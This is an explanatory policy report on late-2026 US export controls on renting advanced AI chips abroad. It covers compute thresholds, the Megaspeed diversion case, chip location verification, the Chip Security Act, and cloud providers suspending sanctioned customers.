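In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal directly regulated renting out computing power, which export rules did not. But it covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Malaysian-owned data center with Nvidia chips would have had no new duties. Commerce had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when the new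 administration revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

The Biden administration had meanwhile tried a much broader approach. In its last week in office, it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies got generous exceptions, and most other countries got quotas. Each recipient was exempt up to a total processing performance (TPP, the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power) of 26,900,000 per year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The quotas would have restricted renting indirectly, by limiting the number of chips in countries where Chinese companies might rent them. After protests from industry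 and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. He argued that the existing controls were physical and that China could sidestep them through the cloud, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill, but it was still not law on December 4, 2026, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among forthcoming legislation.

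The next rule to address renting loosened the controls. In January 2026 the administration opened a route for selling China the H200, an Nvidia chip with the H100's processing speed and more memory. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), cap shipments of the product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers rigorously to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. For most of 2026, a company in Shanghai had to check who was logging in to its H200s, while an operator in Malaysia could rent faster chips to Chinese customers without a license.

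### What triggers a license

BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect when it was published three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, which means it applies immediately and the public can comment afterwards, until January 19, 2027. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

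*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

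The main provision is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips with "knowledge" that they are going to a data center, in any country, that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company from an embargoed country. Officials decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals outright.

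A company counts as being from an embargoed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The 2023 test for companies buying chips now applies to companies renting them. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese, but a company that Chinese founders set up in Singapore, with no parent in China, apparently does not.

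AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a digest of that research firm's reporting, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. That is roughly its practical effect, but the legal mechanism is narrower. The license covers moving the chip or changing its use, and the rental matters only because it is what the chip will be used for. BIS therefore did not have to claim authority over a service, authority that Congress has not clearly given it. Wiley observes that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it on its face.

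The rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a cloud region in Virginia, because chips that stay in the United States are never exported and the rule's stated target is overseas data centers. Lawler's bill, which would control remote access itself, could cover that case, as could the customer checks that Commerce proposed in 2024.

If a data center abroad begins renting chips to a Chinese company above the threshold after the original sale, that change of use requires its own license, which the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change must obtain. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. The rule also covers chips built into foreign machines. Export rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small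 share of American content, but that exemption is not available here.

The rule requires no license for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other uses. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, could benefit from this exemption.

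### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by length keeps a chip from being rated as more powerful just because it works with less precise numbers.

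Dividing the threshold by 15,832 gives 758 H100s, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. Such a server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole group needs about one megawatt, plus something for cooling. At their rated speed those chips would perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Allowing for the time that chips spend waiting for data, 35% of the rated speed is a reasonable assumption:

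10^25 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.35) = 3.8 × 10^7 seconds, or about 14.5 months

The B300, a more recent Nvidia chip, scores about 60,000 because it is much faster on 4-bit numbers than its 16-bit speed would suggest. Only 200 of them are needed to reach the threshold, fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks hold.

| At the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 758 | 200 |
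| Power for the servers | about 1 MW | about 0.4 MW |
| Time for 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic | 14.5 months | 22 months |
| Time for 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic | 7 months | 11 months |

The threshold is therefore stricter for a tenant with newer chips, unless that tenant can train with low-precision arithmetic. If the whole run could use 4-bit arithmetic, the 200 B300s would finish it in under four months.

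The threshold is low for training the most capable models, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 758 H100s about 120 years. The engineers in Malaysia would have been well over it. If each of their 300 servers held eight H100s, the total was about 38 million TPP, three times the limit.

Smaller jobs fit below the threshold. With 758 H100s, adapting an existing open-weight model would take less than five days using 10^23 FLOP, which is ample for many such jobs. Serving users takes even less computation, at about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer. Even if the chips ran at only 10% of their rated speed, because they spend more time waiting for memory when answering questions, they could produce 65 million such answers a day. TPP also measures the chips' speed, not how long they run, so a customer can keep all 758 busy for years without crossing the threshold.

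A company could try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several buildings, so the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, which is close to a description of an ordinary cloud region. Buildings without such links are counted separately. A large training run needs the links, but a chatbot company can put a copy of its model in each of ten unconnected buildings and send each user to whichever one is free.

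The rule's introduction refers to access "to or for an entity", which suggests that each customer's chips are counted separately. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, writes of computing provided to "companies", which suggests a combined total. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 700 H100s in one building, each would be under the limit if counted separately, but their combined total would be nine times the limit. The firm lists the threshold and the counting method as key subjects for comments.

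### Deadlines, countries and model weights

A data center that was already renting to such customers above the threshold on November 19 must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That penalty matters more to an operator that wants next year's chips than to one that has filled its building and has no plans to expand. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared can go ahead until December 21, if they meet certain conditions.

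The rule's second main part applies whoever the tenants are. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the companies involved file reports, monthly ones according to Stan. An American cloud company can keep filling its data center in Singapore without a license for each delivery. The exemption covers only this country requirement, so the same company would still need a license to serve a large Chinese tenant there.

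The reports should also help BIS locate some of the chips. BIS will learn about local companies in the five countries from what applicants write on their license forms.

Another provision concerns chips that Chinese companies design and pay foreign factories to make. Factories must already presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data center chip unless its designer is on an approved list or they can show that it isn't one. The new rule gives factories fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

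Finally, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. That removed a control on exporting the weights, or parameters, of closed AI models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The control had covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but BIS had never enforced it. Without it, a company renting chips abroad needs permission only at the start. Once a licensed tenant, or one below the threshold, has finished training a model, no American rule on weights prevents it from sending the weights to Beijing.

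A large area of open-weight model use also falls outside the rule. If a Thai company downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on rented chips for its own customers, the company needs no license to rent them, because the Chinese developer gets no computing power.

### What a data center operator can know

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids finding out. An operator therefore can't protect itself by not asking where a customer comes from. The rule also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in embargoed countries.

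A careful operator can check company registers, identity documents, bank details and the network addresses that customers log in from, and it always knows how many chips each account uses. Ownership is harder to establish. A chip in Malaysia may belong to an investment fund, sit in another company's building and reach its user through a start-up that leases servers to resellers. Each company in the chain knows the next, but the operator may never have heard of the last, and any of them can change owners during a contract.

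Operators are liable under this standard for carelessness, so one who checks thoroughly but receives convincing forgeries probably has not broken the rule. The computing power has still gone to a customer that should not have had it, and who may be in a country where American investigators cannot question anyone. A stricter duty to check customers would not solve this problem, because the evidence of who controls a shell company is usually somewhere other than the data center.

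The rule mostly applies regardless of what the chips compute. A data center operator in Thailand needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company training a weather model, but not to rent them to a British company training a model that can design pathogens, though it may have needed one to import the chips. The exemption for recommender systems does depend on what the chips compute, and operators will find it the hardest provision to check. They can measure power use and traffic between chips, but training a model to rank videos and training one to write both keep large numbers of chips busy for long periods. Unless the operator inspects the customer's software, it has to take the customer's word, and the customer can change the software the next day.

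### Objections and replies

The first complaints are about money. Nvidia told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. That figure is hard to interpret because a delay for legal review costs far less than a cancellation, and some of the business may be what the rule was meant to stop. Nvidia halted shipments by country, which suggests that the license for the five countries is affecting deals with no Chinese tenant.

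Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies significant but contestable. Officials could treat past deals as violations even if the operators had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. BIS describes the new control as a logical extension of existing ones. This is a good policy argument, since banning companies from buying chips makes little sense if they can rent them without limit. It would be much harder to defend as a reason to punish conduct that BIS had said was outside its rules.

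Host countries can object that they have broken no rule. A Malaysian company that wants to build a local cloud must apply to Washington for its chips, while an American competitor there files reports instead. The American defense is that US companies are easier to investigate and punish, and the Megaspeed case gives grounds for worrying about diversion. But the exception depends on who owns a company, not on how well it checks its customers. It gives governments in the five countries a reason to let American companies run their data centers, which would give Washington more legal control over the buildings as well as the chips. BIS has also warned that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in its licensing system.

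China has long argued that the United States stretches national security to hold back Chinese industry. A test based on where the parent company is located gives that argument some support, because it applies to a games studio as much as to a military supplier. BIS answers that anyone who can train or run advanced models can use them for weapons development, cyberattacks or disinformation. An operator cannot reliably tell these uses from commercial ones, which favors a rule based on the customer. But BIS has exempted recommender systems, so it does distinguish by use where the commercial stakes are high.

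Those who want stricter controls can point out that an interim rule is easy to undo. President Trump left for Asia the day the rule came out, expecting to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, during a fragile trade truce. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back earlier restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. A future deal with China could change the rule without a vote in Congress, and even under the current rule the administration can grant as many licenses as it likes. Senate bills would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced chips to China, have Commerce track chips after sale, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. None of these bills would help an operator see who is behind an account, although tracking would show where the chip is.

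AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training more of their models in China and using chips abroad to answer users' questions. Calculations based on the rule's threshold also support this prediction. If developers do respond this way, the rule will mainly make training harder, by pushing more of it onto the chips available in China.

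## Megaspeed and the problem of knowing where chips are

A license to send chips to a Malaysian data center does little good if nobody can tell whether the chips are still there. Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and US officials suspect that some of it ended up in China. American investigators have been trying since 2024, and Singapore's since 2025, to establish what the company did with its chips. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and as of late November 2026 prosecutors had announced no charges against it.

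### A large buyer with an unclear owner

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore offshoot of a Chinese games company. It took its present name in March 2023, and a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner that November. By November 2025 its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang 2026). Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If each chip cost $30,000 to $40,000, including its share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy 115,000 to 150,000 chips.

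Many of the servers went to Malaysia. Megaspeed's affiliate there, Speedmatrix, rents space in local data centers and imports its own servers and chips, as the Malaysian trade ministry explained in Tan (2026), *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to the chips. This generally needed no American license until the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, but moving the chips to China without a license would have been illegal. Evidence that Chinese firms used Megaspeed's chips therefore doesn't show that the chips left Malaysia.

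Company records don't make clear who was in charge. They list a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, as the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, was a director only from March to November 2023, yet Singapore's police regarded her as chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers in 2025. The company says she left in August 2025.

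### Two investigations of the same company

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. Singapore's police and customs service began their own in February 2025 without knowing about the American one. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), several companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police suspected false declarations and wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

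In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On June 24 BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Alice Huang present, and Singapore learned for the first time that Washington was interested in her. Singapore describes the check as voluntary, but the Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with Commerce, called it an enforcement action. Neither government has published which sites the agents entered or how many chips they counted, so it is unclear whether they inspected the racks in Malaysia or only an office in Singapore.

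Singapore's police impounded Alice Huang's passport the same day. The police needed records from abroad to test the companies' declarations, especially from Supermicro, the American firm that supplied servers. They asked US authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September, and the ministry says it has received little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed offenses over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, so they issued a warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

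The Justice Department took the lead in the US investigation after the June 2025 check. The New York Times reported that Commerce's investigation had stopped after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and cited the agreement of senior Commerce officials. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) covers both that report and Commerce's denial. Officials there said their superiors had not interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia.

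The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of spying for China. China calls the spying claims "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and Singapore never investigated her for espionage. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported that Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23 under pressure from President Trump.

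On the same day, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Sellers now need a license to supply them with any item covered by US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

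The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and its only effect on servers the company already has is to make spare parts harder to get. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that it would stop new shipments of chips either. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), he points out that BIS left out a footnote it often uses to cover foreign-made products, and a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that its rules on advanced computing already cover those chips. The dispute may matter little in practice, because all seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, and the November rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to any of the three.

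### What is established

The governments' statements establish that Megaspeed was under investigation, that agents visited it and that Nvidia stopped selling to it. Nobody has publicly established that any Megaspeed chip reached China. BIS based the blacklisting on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a summary of the listing, notes that the agency gave no chip models, quantities or sites.

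Megaspeed says it ran a lawful business and cooperated with the American inspections. On November 12 it announced that a US law firm would carry out a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors, as reported in CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could do much to establish where the chips are if investigators can match its results against Nvidia's sales records and enter the buildings themselves. Otherwise, outsiders would be relying on a count that Megaspeed paid for.

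### How officials look for a chip

Different parties hold records of a chip's sale and shipment. Nvidia knows which server maker bought it, the server maker knows its customer, and customs officers in each country have the exporter's declaration of the shipment's contents and destination. When chips are diverted, usually one of those records is false or the chips were moved again after the last accurate record was made.

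Governments can punish false declarations. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offenses including fraud over server purchases, which can bring up to 20 years in prison. But Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police investigate false statements made in Singapore, not breaches of American rules. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, and it began requiring one to export, re-export or tranship high-performance American AI chips only in July 2025, after Megaspeed had been buying chips for two years.

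An inspector can compare the serial numbers on the racks with those on the seller's list. A label can end up on the wrong machine, so reading the number stored inside the chip is better.

Electricity use offers a rougher check. If Megaspeed's 115,000 to 150,000 chips were all H100s, their servers would need roughly 150 to 190 megawatts when busy, not counting cooling. A utility could see whether Speedmatrix's buildings were using close to that much. Low consumption would not prove diversion, since the chips might be idle or in storage, but it would help inspectors decide where to go first.

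BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. Its agents may check a buyer before BIS grants a license or visit after delivery to see that the goods arrived, but they need the host government's consent. Since October 2022, BIS has had some leverage over governments that withhold it. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder, and after another 60 days it can move toward blacklisting the company.

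The agency is short of staff. As recently as 2025 it had one export control officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In fiscal year 2023 it completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, across all kinds of controlled products.

Counting every chip would take too long, but inspectors don't have to. If a tenth of the servers at a site are missing, checking 30 chosen at random from the seller's list gives a 96% chance of finding at least one gap:

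1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If only one chip in a hundred is missing, inspectors need to check about 300 to be 95% sure of detecting the shortfall, which is perhaps a few days' work. It is harder to get into the building without warning and with a complete list of serial numbers. Servers can also be moved out the week after an inspection. Malaysia's trade ministry warned that its visits to data centers Speedmatrix uses were routine industry monitoring and did not clear the company.

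Penalties deter companies that have something to lose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) page includes a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, for sending goods worth $126 million through its Korean subsidiary to a blacklisted Chinese company. Applied Materials has profits to pay with and a business to protect, but a trading company set up for a few deals may have neither by the time investigators reach it.

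### How many chips get through

Any estimate of chip smuggling has to account for undetected cases. One approach adds up known cases and scales the total, which requires guessing what share of cases is detected. Another compares the chips a country imports with those its data centers appear to hold, but chips in legitimate storage or at private sites distort that comparison.

Epoch AI's estimate is the largest, and the upper end of its range is more than five times the lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, relies heavily on press reports and covers only 2024. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 on sales in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. The joint statement on Megaspeed adds a figure from criminal cases. The table converts dollar amounts to chips at the same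 $30,000 to $40,000 each.

| Source | Period | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Statistical model |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Press reports and other evidence |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion, or 25,000 to 33,000 chips | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews |
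| Department of Justice | Cases charged since January 2025 | "Billions" of dollars, so at least about 50,000 chips | Allegations against 17 defendants in six investigations |

At the three-month rate reported by the Financial Times, a full year of smuggling would come to 100,000 to 130,000 chips, close to the median estimate for 2024. But those three months followed a sudden cut in legal supply and may have been unusually busy, so the match is weaker than it looks. Epoch's total is larger partly because it covers several years and counts a newer chip as more than one H100. By every estimate smuggling is more than negligible, but the estimates differ too much to show whether a new enforcement measure has reduced it.

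None of the figures includes chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers. So if all of Megaspeed's chips are still in Malaysia, the table should not count any of them, even if many of its users were in Beijing.

### Timing a reply

Location verification is a way to check on a chip without sending anyone. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip, and a server at a known location uses it in three steps:

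1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and stops the clock.

Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is random, and an ordinary computer nearby can't answer in the chip's place because only the chip has the key. That computer can forward the question to the real chip, but forwarding takes time and makes the chip appear farther away.

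A signal in fibre covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and it has to travel out and back. The greatest possible distance is therefore

distance ≤ 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply in 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometers. A cheater could use a radio or laser link through the air, where signals travel at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the cautious limit is 750 kilometers.

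This is more than enough for chips in southern Malaysia. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, even over a perfect link through the air. Location is harder to verify in northern Vietnam because the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 320 kilometers from Hanoi, so a 5-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from either country. The server would have to be close to the data center and require a reply in about a millisecond.

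A quick reply proves that a chip is near, because the chip can't send its answer faster than physics allows. But a reply can be slow for reasons other than distance, since the chip can delay its answer, cables take indirect routes, and routers add delay. Some data centers also keep their machines off the internet for security, so a missing reply isn't evidence of smuggling, though it is a reason to send an inspector.

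A quick reply is evidence of a chip's location only if the key stays secret, since anyone who copied the key could answer from a machine in the right place. The reply also shows the location only at the moment it arrives. Weekly checks would reveal a missing server within about a week, by which time it could be in China, but investigators would at least know which server to look for. Singapore's police had to request records from abroad to find out whether any servers had left Malaysia.

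Location verification also can't identify the user or the purpose. A chip in Malaysia would pass whether it was training a Chinese company's model or a hospital's. Chip features that would report the work being done are a separate, much less developed idea that matters mostly for treaties. So location checks could help enforce the ban on shipping chips to China, but not the limit on renting them, and they can't show whether the resulting AI is safe.

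### A bill in Congress and software from Nvidia

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable detection of diversion, as far as practicable with techniques feasible at the time.

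Commerce could choose among several mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. An attestation is a company's own statement about where its chips are, so a smuggler's front company could sign a false one. Inspections would need far more staff than BIS has had in the region.

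Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, which a company could prepare for. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound. Inspections at random times or very short notice would leave the company no time to rearrange the racks. The sampling calculation above assumes surprise inspections for the same reason.

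The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

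Nvidia's own software supports Foster's account. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built a tool that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Data center operators can choose to install it, and it was to work first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which have stronger security features for proving their identity. Nvidia presents it mainly as a way to monitor the health of large groups of chips. An optional tool won't catch people who intend to break the rules, because they won't install it. If the law required chips to reply, a missing reply would at least give investigators a reason to look.

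Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. Lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes, and OpenAI was among the AI developers backing the package of chip bills. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The committee's text would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred once the requirement takes effect, so a server already in Malaysia that stays with its owner would apparently fall outside it.

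China objects to building tracking features into chips. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for such features in advanced chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches, which would let someone secretly control the chips or turn them off.

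A timing check doesn't require a kill switch, since the server only sends a request and measures how long the reply takes. But the chip's owner can't easily confirm that nothing else was added. Nvidia writes the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, and a government that could order the company to add a location check might later order it to add something else. Buyers in Europe or the Gulf could reasonably have the same worry. Nvidia has said it expects to publish the source code of the part of its monitoring software that runs on customers' machines, so that they can inspect what it sends. That would address some of the concern, but not the part about firmware.

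## Cloud companies that cut off customers

Nvidia can refuse to sell Megaspeed another chip, but it can't take back the ones it has delivered. A cloud provider keeps the machines and gives the customer a login, so it can end that customer's access in minutes. In 2025 Microsoft did this to an Indian oil refiner and an Israeli military unit, and court staff accused it of doing the same to an international prosecutor. The three cases show who can make a provider act, how much the provider knows when it does, and how long the effect lasts, though none was an attempt to stop a dangerous AI model.

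### The prosecutor's email

On February 6, 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Such sanctions forbid American companies, wherever they operate, to provide services to the person named. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press article citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

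Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to ...", according to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*. This denial is compatible with the staff's account, because one person can lose a mailbox while the institution keeps its contract. Microsoft spoke of a "disconnection" but would not explain the word or the process behind it, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. The court would not comment either.

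Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president in Britain, told a House of Commons committee in February 2026 that the court had made the decision. The transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), also records an MP telling him that Microsoft had to follow the sanction and so Khan was cut off. Milward began his reply with "We did", then repeated that the court switches its own users on and off. Microsoft reportedly asked for a correction afterwards, so his evidence doesn't settle who closed the account. Whoever closed it did so because Washington had sanctioned Khan, and needed no evidence about how he had used his email.

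The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with Open Desk, an open-source alternative, according to the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025).

### Two suppliers and an Indian refinery

European Union sanctions can also lead a cloud company to cut off a customer. On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-biggest refinery and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within ten days, Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to their email and company data. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes Nayara's complaint that it had fully paid for its licenses. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, and sued Microsoft.

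The legal basis for the suspension was weaker than in Khan's case. EU sanctions bind foreign companies only for business they do at least partly in the EU, and Nayara's dispute was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. Nayara argued that neither Indian law nor the contract allowed the suspension, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. The court issued notice to Microsoft on July 28, but Microsoft restored the services before the July 30 hearing and Nayara withdrew its petition, so no judge ruled on the argument. ThePrint also dates the cutoff to July 28, which would mean the outage lasted at most two days. Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

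SAP, the German business software company, blocked Nayara's technical support that same month and kept it blocked. On September 21, 2026, the Delhi High Court ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to restore the service (Jha, *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*). The court found that the suspension was, on first examination, a breach of contract (Business Standard, *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services*, 2026). The order is interim. EU sanctions bind SAP's German parent wherever it does business, so the group may face an Indian court order to provide a service that EU law prohibits. The same sanctions thus led to an outage of a few days for Nayara with one supplier and 14 months with the other.

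### A storage account in the Netherlands

No government ordered the third cutoff. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) responded on August 15 that its standard terms prohibit such use and that it had asked the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft disabled some, but not all, of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

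Smith's staff memo in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* describes how the reviewers focused on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the ministry's content. They found information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith wrote that this supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, but he did not say that Microsoft had established what the files contained.

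The memo suggests that a provider can police its customers from records only to a point. Emails and internal documents can contain far more than a bill does, because employees who help a large customer learn about its plans. But Microsoft needed the journalists' reporting to know where to look, and Smith acknowledged that their sources had information the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May, had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

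The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit had already removed its data when Microsoft closed the account.

### What a provider can see

Every provider has to bill its customers and keep its machines running, and both tasks produce records.

| What the provider has | What it can show | What it leaves open |
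|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who signed up and who pays | Who controls a shell company, or who uses resold capacity |
| Chip-hours | The most computing the customer could have done | Whether the chips were busy, and with what |
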